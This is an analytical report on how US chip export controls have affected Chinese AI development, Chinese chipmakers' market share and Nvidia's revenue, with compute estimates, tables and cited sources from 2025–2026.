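Other Chinese models soon overtook V4 Pro. In July the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 57, against 51 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 44 for V4 Pro. K3 was comparable to GPT-5.5, then about three months old, but still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are hard to compare over time. Moonshot's earlier K2.6 scored 54 in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from April, and 44 in July, presumably because the firm had revised its index. K3 was weaker at hacking than you would expect from its overall score.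 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent leading models.

News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese models as a small percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). The index uses scores from Arena, a site where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, as Fortune explains. An Arena score has no natural zero, so a percentage of it means little. If the leader has about 1,500 points, 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and users would prefer its answer about 56 per cent of the time. The Next Web compares this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023, but those are differences in benchmark results, which are measured in a different unit.

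Percentages from a single source are more useful. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed during 2026, although CFR thought in the spring that it might be widening because American companies were using AI to develop their next models faster.

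All these measures cover only released models, and American developers hold back some of their best. The measures also don't show how many people a company can serve, which depends even more directly on chips.

### What have Chinese developers done with few chips?

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the best-known evidence against the controls, largely because V3's reported training cost was only $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated that figure by assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each of its 2,048 H800 chips, which ran for 2.8 million chip-hours in total. According to its technical report, the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes wages and the purchase of the chips, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation in all. The company later put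 the cost of R1 at $294,000, on 512 H800s, but that covered only the extra training that turned V3 into a model that reasons step by step.

V3 also shows only what a good team could do with chips that the first, weak version of the controls allowed, so it is little evidence about the later controls.

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large is a better test, because Tencent trained it on H20s. The model uses 52 billion parameters at a time, and Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion tokens:

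6 × 52 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

An H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If Tencent achieved 40 per cent of that rate, 10,000 H20s would have finished its training run in about six weeks, compared with about six days for as many H100s. Six weeks is tolerable, but Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 was seventeen times as large and would have taken about two years on the same H20s. A company with weak chips can train a good model of modest size, but the largest runs are impractical unless it has a great many chips.

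Epoch AI's estimates show that Chinese developers have mostly stayed with modest runs.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Epoch AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| xAI Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
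| Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Two Chinese models suggest that capability doesn't depend on compute alone. DeepSeek's R1 matched Grok 3 with about 1/88 of the compute. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 1/16 of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to GPT-5, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

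### Can better methods replace chips?

Part of the explanation is the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent all use. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a selector that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Using all of them would have taken about eighteen times as much arithmetic. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model of the same quality would have fewer parameters than V3.

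Mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the chips still have to store every expert. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. That is the memory of eighteen H100s. The design therefore suits a country with slow processors, but it needs plenty of the high-bandwidth memory that Chinese chipmakers find hard to get.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. An H800 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, and each number takes half the space. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so rounding errors build up. DeepSeek's engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale and added long sums at higher precision. In their comparisons, the model's prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of a 16-bit run's. This method depended on American hardware. Huawei's 910C does not support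 the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used, although the newer Ascend 950 does.

Other efficiency gains only offset limits that the controls had imposed. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for moving data, to cope with the slower connections between chips. A company with H100s has less need to do this.

American developers can also use these methods and the software behind Hunyuan-Large, which weakens critics' inference that China can manage without the chips. Google researchers were early developers of mixture-of-experts language models, and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b uses that design. DeepSeek also publishes its methods in detail, whereas the leading American companies keep most of theirs secret. If anything, this exchange of methods favours the side with more chips.

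Suppose that everyone uses the same methods, and that effective compute (the number of chips times the efficiency with which developers use them) grows g-fold a year at the frontier. A developer with 1/R of the leader's compute then reaches the same level after a delay of

ln R / ln g years

Multiplying McGuire's 4.2-fold annual growth in the largest training runs by Amodei's fourfold annual gain from better methods gives a g of about 17, so a tenfold disadvantage in compute means a delay of about ten months. Efficiency gains that everyone shares leave R unchanged but shorten the delay, because everyone reaches each level sooner.

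The formula predicts a delay of a year for Kimi K2 Thinking if GPT-5 is the standard, and 20 months if Grok 4 is. By Epoch AI's method, the actual delay was just under seven months. The estimates for the two American models are speculative, but Chinese developers seem to have some advantage that the formula leaves out.

### Training on American models' answers

One such advantage is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error. To teach a model to reason, a company has it attempt each problem many times and rewards the attempts that succeed, which takes far more compute than training a model to copy one successful answer.

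DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. A copy trained by trial and error solved 47 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, while a copy trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 solved 73 per cent.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It reported more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and about 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three, but even if its numbers are right, distillation cannot have replaced most of the training. At a generous 10,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges make 160 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation replaces the expensive last stage of training, but the developer still needs chips for the first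 stage.

Distillation could also explain why Chinese models follow US models closely but do not overtake them. A model trained on another model's answers can nearly match that model soon after its release, but has trouble surpassing it.

American developers have since made distillation harder. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its GLM-5.5 model. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Some of the apparent effect of the chip shortage therefore comes from Chinese developers having fewer American model outputs to train on.

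### Which models did developers train on Chinese chips?

The clearest example of a large model trained on Chinese chips is Huawei's Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained the model on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. That is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as DeepSeek's V3 needed, so large training runs on Chinese chips are possible. But Pangu Ultra was not among the leading Chinese models. In January 2026 Z.ai said it had trained GLM-Image, a much smaller image generator, entirely on Ascend chips. Both claims come from the developers, who have reason to advertise Chinese hardware because Beijing wants companies to use it.

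The leading Chinese language models seem to depend on American chips. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on Nvidia H800s, according to its technical report. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but had gone back to Nvidia chips after repeated failures. In February 2026 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, which would mean that someone had broken the controls. This is only an allegation, and DeepSeek would be unlikely to confirm it if it were true.

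The best evidence for the newest GLM and Kimi models is indirect. According to The Business Times, the November 2026 rule on remote access could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027, and Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Neither developer would have much to fear from losing overseas compute if it could train its flagship model on Ascend chips in China.

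### Signs of a shortage

Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek said that the model contained less knowledge about the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had trained it with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a large amount to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less.

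The most explicit statement came from Tencent's president, Martin Lau, on an earnings call on 18 November 2026. Lau said that both rented and company-owned compute were constrained, that training would inevitably suffer, and that the next Hunyuan model might take longer, according to *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. His words deserve more weight than the anonymous reports about Z.ai and Moonshot, because a listed company takes a risk if it misleads investors. Even so, Lau was mostly forecasting delays. He spoke within days of the new rule, and data centres have until February 2027 to get licences under it. An executive whose model is late also has an incentive to blame US policy rather than the company's engineers.

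Shortages of compute for running models have been easier to observe. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from software developers for almost three weeks in February 2025 because its servers could not keep up with demand. Z.ai cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth in January 2026. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, it said that a lack of high-end compute limited how many requests it could handle, and that prices would fall once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived. American companies have also had to limit use of popular services, so rationing alone does not prove that the controls caused these shortages.

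A shortage of chips does not always hurt the running of models more than their training. *小微日活3000万*, by the Chinese technology blogger 卫夕指北 (2026), reports from the same call that the new rule had not affected Tencent's running of models or its cloud revenue. Tencent's cloud business grew by 35 per cent in the quarter, up from 21 per cent in the previous one, and had begun renting out processors to others. Alibaba, however, expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and to return to its earlier pace only in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

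Companies can move some chips between training models and running them. A company short of compute must either turn customers away or postpone its next model, and Lin's remark suggests that companies often put customers first. Chinese chips are also more useful for running models than for training them, because customers' requests can go to separate groups of chips, while a training run needs thousands to work together. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that both companies are counting on domestic processors for cloud growth.

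### How much of the gap comes from the controls?

The gap was longest in May 2024, although Chinese companies had been able to buy H800s for most of the time since the first rule. It has since shortened, even as the controls became stricter, so the timing does not suggest that the controls had a simple effect. Chinese developers had started later on large language models and were still catching up in May 2024. Many could also use stockpiled or rented chips. No leading Chinese model has yet come out of a period in which the controls cut off both sources.

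Chinese companies would probably have had fewer chips than American ones even without export controls, because they have less money to spend. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web, though these figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out Chinese government funds.

The delay formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the delay the controls caused. With g at 17, the American compute lead of 5.6 to one at the end of 2025 implies a delay of about seven months, close to the average Epoch AI measured. At the 4.4 to one estimated for a world without the controls, the delay would have been about six months, so the controls on chip sales had delayed China by one month. If every assumption about the missing chips is chosen to make the controls look as effective as possible, the figure rises to three and a half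 months.

This calculation probably understates the effect, for two reasons. It treats each country as a single developer, although China's chips are spread over many companies that do not share them. It also leaves out the controls on chipmaking equipment, without which Huawei might have had much better chips to sell.

The November rule could add to the delay. Chips rented abroad made up just over a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, and losing all of them would lengthen the predicted delay by about two months. Companies that depend on renting would lose more, as Moonshot's forecast implies. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the rule and the crackdown on distillation as a combined threat. The two reinforce each other, because a developer that can no longer copy answers from American models needs more compute to produce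 its own.

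## Have the controls made China more self-reliant?

The controls have almost certainly brought Chinese chipmakers some customers sooner than they would otherwise have won them. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from up to 90 per cent in 2023 to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, when Huawei had 28 per cent. It is much harder to say how much of that change the controls caused, because China has been paying to replace foreign chips since 2014, and since 2025 Beijing has told companies to avoid some Nvidia products. The chip controls also bring orders to Chinese factories that American controls on chipmaking equipment slow down.

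### The backfire claim

Critics who say the controls have backfired argue that they caused Chinese companies to replace American chips with Chinese ones, which the companies would otherwise have done later or not at all. The technology consultant Paul Triolo writes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls have "demonstrably accelerated" the development of Chinese alternatives. The economist Lee Branstetter does not oppose the controls, but says in *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* (2024) that they gave Huawei strong reasons to replace restricted parts and that it did so with "unanticipated speed".

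To establish the claim, a critic would have to show that:

1. Chinese makers now sell more chips, and better ones, than before the controls.
2. They would be selling fewer by now without the controls, given what the Chinese government was already doing.
3. The extra orders have helped them more than the controls on equipment and memory have hurt them.

Even then, the controls would be a mistake only if this head start matters more than the compute China has gone without.

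Market share is poor evidence for any of this, because a company's share rises when a competitor leaves. The Chinese share is

D / (D + F)

where D is the number of Chinese chips sold and F the number of foreign ones. In 2025 D was about 1.65 million and F about 2.36 million, which gives 41 per cent. If the United States had blocked half of the foreign chips and Chinese factories had made no more than before, the share would have been 58 per cent, although China would have had fewer chips.

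### Who sells AI chips in China?

Jensen Huang says Nvidia had about 95 per cent of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). ALLPCB, an electronics supplier, puts Huawei's share at about 10 per cent in 2022 and slightly lower in early 2023. In December 2023, Reuters still put Nvidia's share at as much as 90 per cent, in a story Lincoln Daily News republished as *After US curbs, Tencent and small chip designers chase Nvidia's China*.

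Estimates for later years come from the brokerage Bernstein and the market research firm IDC. Bernstein's are in its *中国AI芯片大报告* and TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025), and IDC's are in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

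| Period | Nvidia | Chinese makers | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | up to 90% | 17% | Reuters (Nvidia), Bernstein (Chinese makers) |
| 2024 | 66% | not given | Bernstein |
| 2025 | 55% | 41% | IDC |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | at least 47% | IDC |

The last figure is the total for the five largest Chinese makers. The estimates may not all measure the same thing, but they all show a change in the same direction.

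Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, about 530,000 (44 per cent) fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000, so its gain made up for at most about half of Nvidia's loss. IDC's market-share figures imply that all makers together sold about 2 million chips in those six months, no more than in an average half of 2025. Chinese makers were therefore taking sales from Nvidia in a market where the number of chips sold had stopped growing, despite a worldwide boom. The total computing power sold may still have grown, since one Huawei 910C does about five times as much arithmetic as an Nvidia H20.

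IDC does not say which Nvidia chips it counted, or whether they include the B200, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Known H200 deliveries account for only a small part of the 678,000. Nvidia has also kept a larger share of the market than Bernstein forecast in December 2025, when it predicted 8 per cent for Nvidia and about 50 per cent for Huawei in 2026. Despite China's gains in market share, American chips still lead for the most demanding work, as Li (2026) notes in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

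Individual purchases are better evidence of what caused the switch. In August 2023 Baidu, a longtime Nvidia customer, ordered 1,600 of Huawei's 910B chips for 200 servers, according to Quartz's *Thanks to US curbs, Chinese internet giants are seeking suppliers*. Baidu could still legally buy Nvidia's A800 at the time, so the order looks like insurance against the tighter rule that followed in October. After that rule, Nvidia could offer Chinese buyers only the H20 and similar chips. Caixin Global (2024) reported that these did not meet their needs and that Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek were considering Huawei's chips instead. The controls affected buyers' decisions in these cases. But 1,600 chips is a tiny order, and China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's later losses to Chinese policy as well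 as American restrictions.

### China's plans before 2022, and its orders since 2025

The Chinese government published a national plan for the chip industry in June 2014 and set up a state investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, a few months later. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, came with a target of making 70 per cent of core components and materials at home within ten years. According to *Factbox-How Huawei plans to rival Nvidia in the AI chip business* (Ye, 2023), Huawei had been building its AI chip line for four years by late 2023, so it began about three years before the chip controls.

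The Big Fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in its second in 2019, and 344 billion in its third in May 2024. The second round was 1.5 times the first and the third was 1.7 times the second, so its funding grew only slightly faster after the controls than before them.

Beijing sought self-reliance before the controls, but it had made little progress in AI chips while Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best. After eight years of state investment in the chip industry, Nvidia still had about 90% of the market.

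The United States had also restricted chip sales to China before these controls. In 2015 it refused to let Intel supply processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. A year later another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place using Chinese processors. The refusal did not start the work on those processors, though people often cite it as a case of backfire. Chinese engineers had already built a large supercomputer with an earlier processor of the same family in 2011. The refusal may still have brought TaihuLight more money and attention.

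Since 2025 Beijing has itself restricted purchases of foreign chips. That August it urged companies not to buy Nvidia's H20. In September the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for China. In November Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30 per cent complete. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was considering limiting H200 imports to less than half of what companies had asked for.

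The government also pays companies to switch to Chinese chips. The German research institute MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* describes energy subsidies for data centres that use these chips, which need more electricity for the same work. Fortune (2026) reported a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80 per cent of core technologies such as chips.

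The argument that the controls backfired depends largely on whether Beijing would have given these orders without them. Beijing may always have wanted to, and acted once Huawei had a usable product. Or the controls may have taught Beijing that Washington could cut off supply at any time, as it did with the H20 in April 2025, in which case the orders are themselves an effect of the controls. Both explanations are plausible and could be partly true. American officials also gave Beijing a reason to refuse the chips. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China its fourth-best chips and get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that senior Chinese officials found this insulting and that it contributed to the campaign against the H20.

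### More customers, but too few machines

The chip controls bring Huawei customers, but the controls on equipment and memory limit how many chips it can sell them. MERICS expects output to stay constrained in the near future because all Chinese AI chip companies depend on SMIC's factories. When those factories are full, more orders mostly raise prices instead of output, as they did for Huawei's customers in 2026.

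The orders can still help in the longer run. Higher revenue pays for research and new production lines. Engineers at Baidu or Tencent who adapt their software to Huawei's chips also find faults that Huawei can correct. Once they have adapted the software, they have less reason to go back to Nvidia.

In 2025, Bernstein thought the main bottlenecks were chip factories and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. It expected Chinese makers to supply 55 per cent of the market by 2027, when it thought they might lack customers rather than capacity. If that happens, Huawei will benefit much more than it does now from a home market without Nvidia's best chips.

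The controls on chips and on chipmaking machines should therefore be judged separately. Chinese chipmakers would benefit most if the United States restricted chips but sold China the best machines, because they would have both the customers and the means to supply them. The opposite policy, selling chips but restricting machines, would help them least. The United States has restricted both. So far, the restrictions on machines and memory have probably reduced Huawei's sales more than the chip controls have increased them, since Huawei could sell more chips than it can make.

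The equipment controls may also have backfired. Triolo argues that they have made China's leading toolmakers good enough to compete with American ones outside China. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. But Chinese factories also bought more foreign machines while they could. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024. The hardest machine to replace is ASML's extreme ultraviolet tool. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could produce the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip.

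### What do the studies measure?

Most research on American restrictions and Chinese innovation uses patents, and the best data end before October 2022. In *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the trade and technology disputes of the first Trump administration. They counted monthly patent applications in 39,076 fields of technology from 2015 to 2020. They treated an application by an American inventor in China, or by a Chinese inventor abroad, as a sign that knowledge had crossed the border. They then used a statistical method to group fields that reacted similarly.

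Yang and colleagues found no significant overall effect on applications, but applications fell sharply in a few fields, especially those that rely on basic science and those where China was close behind the United States. This suggests that restrictions interrupt exchange in particular fields, but it does not show whether Chinese companies then developed the missing technology themselves.

A 2024 article in *Management Science* by Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei addresses that question more directly. They used patent citations to measure how far American and Chinese technology had separated in each field. In fields where the two had moved further apart, Chinese firms produced more patents but had lower productivity and market value. One would expect this if firms were replacing foreign technology with worse or more expensive versions of their own. Their data also come from before the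 chip controls.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, look at software instead. Their measure is the number of times developers "forked" a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. To fork a project is to make one's own copy of it, usually to change or build on it. They compared activity around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export control rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Projects related to language models gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week from developers they classed as Chinese, and 0.012 from those they classed as American. The difference between the two changes is

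0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131 forks per project per week

or about one extra fork every eight weeks for each project. Subtracting the American change is meant to remove whatever affected both countries, such as growing interest in AI. This is a difference-in-differences design, and it identifies an effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

There are several reasons to doubt that here. Jin and colleagues did not know where the developers were, so they guessed from the time of day, counting everything up to hour 17 as Chinese and everything later as American. If the hours are in Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, the "Chinese" group also includes the European working day and the morning in New York. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidises American factories and research, so it is an odd event to include, although the gap was widest around the export controls.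 DeepSeek also released V3, a popular downloadable model, less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, within the five weeks the study follows. Some of the extra forks may have been a reaction to it.

Jin and colleagues write only that the restrictions are "associated" with more open development. They also found that Chinese policy documents had been promoting open innovation since 2015 and that China's five-year plans had made technological self-reliance a priority. Chinese developers also relied heavily on American open models, which is the opposite of self-reliance. Still, a company that fears losing access to foreign services has reason to prefer software it can keep and change.

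The largest of these datasets covers the scientific ideas in Chinese patents. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) translated the titles and abstracts of 6.7 million Chinese patents and searched them for scientific phrases from earlier papers. This linked 6.4 million patents to 38 million papers.

| Share of the linked phrases | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
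| Found in papers from China | 1% | 26% |
| Found in papers from the United States | 32% | 17% |
| Recent phrases that first appeared in China | 7% | 46% |
| Recent phrases that first appeared in the United States | 21% | 12% |

China overtook the United States on the first measure in 2021, the year before the chip controls, so the controls cannot have caused the change. If anything, the study supports those who say that Chinese self-reliance was growing anyway. But the study concerns science, while SMIC's main problem is that it cannot buy certain machines. A shared phrase also doesn't prove that an inventor learned anything from the paper. And high-performance computing, the field closest to AI data centres, was one of three fields where Chinese patents still had more in common with American papers.

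Research spending is another possible sign of substitution. Huawei, which BIS put on the Entity List in May 2019, spent 59.6 billion yuan on research and development in 2015, 131.7 billion in 2019 and 179.7 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. Its spending grew by about 22 per cent a year before the listing and 6 per cent a year after it. But Huawei still raised research spending from 15 per cent of revenue in 2019 to 25 per cent in 2022, even though its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. The listing seems to have made Huawei put more of its income into research while leaving it with less income than it would have had.

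### The Cold War controls

The United States and its allies tried something similar against the Soviet bloc. From 1950 to 1994, the members of a committee called CoCom used shared lists to restrict sales of goods such as advanced computers and chipmaking equipment to communist countries. This gave the bloc a strong reason to make its own. In the late 1960s, its governments decided to copy the IBM System/360, a family of American computers from 1964. The first copies appeared in 1972, after IBM had begun selling the next generation.

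East Germany went furthest with chips. In 1988 it presented a one-megabit memory chip, which Japanese companies were already making in large quantities. It could also make a smaller, 256-kilobit chip, but not at a commercially viable cost. In October 1989 the head of its planning commission, Gerhard Schürer, told the leadership that this chip cost 534 marks to make and sold for 4 to 5 West German marks on the world market.

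The Soviet bloc's experience shows that denying a country technology does not by itself create a competitive industry there. But denial may not have caused the bloc's failure, because centrally planned economies also fell behind in goods that the West was willing to sell them. China is better placed to develop substitutes. Its chip designers compete for customers, it makes much of the world's electronics, and many of its engineers have studied or worked abroad. CoCom also bound most of the advanced economies from the start, whereas American chip controls depend on a few governments that sometimes disagree with Washington.

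China itself has developed a technology after losing foreign help. The Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear advisers in 1960, and China tested an atomic bomb four years later. But a weapons programme needs only a small number of devices and can pay almost any price for them, while AI companies need millions of chips at prices their customers can afford.

### Would selling chips have kept China dependent?

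Until 2022, Chinese companies could choose between Nvidia and subsidised Chinese makers, and nearly all of them chose Nvidia. Their engineers had written years of software for Nvidia's chips, and no Chinese product was good enough to justify rewriting it. This supports Huang's position and makes it likely that China would have bought fewer Huawei chips by 2026 if it had had free access to the best American ones.

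It's less certain that this would have lasted. Foreign companies sold China high-speed trains from 2004 and shared the technology as a condition of the contracts. Within about a decade, Chinese manufacturers supplied nearly the whole home market and were competing abroad. China has made less progress with airliners. Its C919, which entered service in 2023, still flies with engines from a French-American joint venture. AI chips are like the trains in that China's government badly wants to replace foreign ones, and like airliners in that they are very hard to make.

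The claim that the controls backfired is a better argument against imposing them in the first place than for lifting them now. The United States cleared the H20 for sale again in July 2025 and announced that December that it would allow the H200 too, but Beijing has discouraged or limited purchases of both. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products, as their orders for millions of RTX PRO 5500s show, but they can't buy chips that their government keeps out. The United States has also changed its rules almost every year since 2022, which makes a promise of steady supply harder to believe.

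Keeping China dependent is also a problematic goal because dependence gives the United States leverage only if Washington might one day cut off supply. The more likely a cutoff seems, the more reason China has to pay for alternatives. Branstetter similarly warns that using American dominance of the chip industry as a weapon risks undermining the sources of that dominance. A government that never intended to use the leverage would still gain the sales revenue, but would have to accept whatever Chinese companies did with the chips.

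## What do the controls cost the United States and its allies?

The best-documented cost of the chip controls falls on Nvidia. It has written off $4.9 billion of products for China since 2025 and gave up about $10 billion of sales in the spring and summer of 2025, but its total revenue has more than doubled since then. There is no good evidence yet that the controls have reduced American chip research. Chinese retaliation and friction with allies may cost more, but they are harder to measure, partly because China was also responding to American tariffs.

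A company's loss is not always the country's loss. If Nvidia cannot sell a chip in Shanghai but sells it in Texas for the same price, neither the company nor the country loses anything. If nobody else buys it, Nvidia's shareholders lose the profit and the government loses the tax on it, which is about a sixth of the profit at Nvidia's current rate. The 25 per cent charge on H200s costs Nvidia money but raises revenue for the Treasury. Losses also differ in how long they last. A write-off happens once, but the effects of never starting a research project could last a decade.

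### Nvidia's losses

When the government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and parts orders, because few customers outside China wanted the chip. It also said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next, according to Alpha Spread, a stock research site. Together, these forgone sales equal about 12 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in that half-year. Adding the charge to them would count some of the loss twice, because the price of an unsold chip already includes the cost of making it. Nvidia later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge. AMD lost less. It took a charge of about $800 million on the MI308, its own chip for China, and expected to lose $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025.

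The American controls are less clearly to blame for Nvidia's later problems selling to China. In August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company could sell up to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political problems eased, as Fortune (2025) reported. It sold about $50 million, because Beijing was discouraging purchases. By May 2026 BIS had cleared H200 sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). In its August 2026 quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) reported a further $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and orders, and said it had been unable to pass on any of the 25 per cent tariff to customers. On the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026, the tariff would come to about $600 million if customs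 valued the chips at their selling price.

China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Its share now depends on whether sales are counted by the customer's headquarters or by where the products are shipped. In the quarter to July 2026, direct customers headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong accounted for $7.9 billion, or 8 per cent, but they may have the products shipped elsewhere. Shipments to China of Hopper chips, the H200's generation, were worth less than $0.9 billion, so most of the $7.9 billion must have come from other products or from equipment bound for other countries. The licensed sales in the following quarter were about 2 per cent of revenue. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre compute in China for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

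Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 103 per cent from a year earlier, and net profit of $65.3 billion. At that rate, it takes about a week to make a profit equal to the $4.9 billion it wrote off. Another estimate of what the H20 restriction cost comes from the company's bonus rules, which automatically lowered the top revenue goal for the 2026 fiscal year from $190 billion to $160 billion, according to The Energy Mag. Nvidia's revenue that year was $216 billion, so executives would have met even the original goal.

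### Did the chips find other buyers?

Losing Chinese customers reduces a company's sales only if it then has chips left over:

lost sales = max(0, S − D)

S is the number of chips the company can supply, and D is the number that customers outside China would buy at the current price. The formula assumes that Chinese customers would have bought any chips left over. If Nvidia can supply 10 million chips and other customers want 12 million, it loses no sales. If they want only 9 million, it loses a million sales.

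Nvidia has usually had more demand than it could supply, and it still reported supply constraints in August 2026. Similarly, when TSMC lost Huawei, one of its largest customers, in 2020, other customers took over the capacity, and TSMC's revenue grew by about a quarter in 2021.

Unmet demand elsewhere does not offset losses on stock that only China wants, like the H20. It also matters less in the long run, because a company can expand its supply. Nvidia raised its commitments to buy supplies and capacity from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, and then to $390 billion. It would presumably have committed to more if it had expected large Chinese orders as well. In May 2025 Jensen Huang told investors that a $50 billion Chinese market was effectively closed to American industry. Sales of that size would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's revenue at its late-2026 rate. Unlike the write-offs,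 that loss could recur every year, although Beijing might not allow purchases on that scale.

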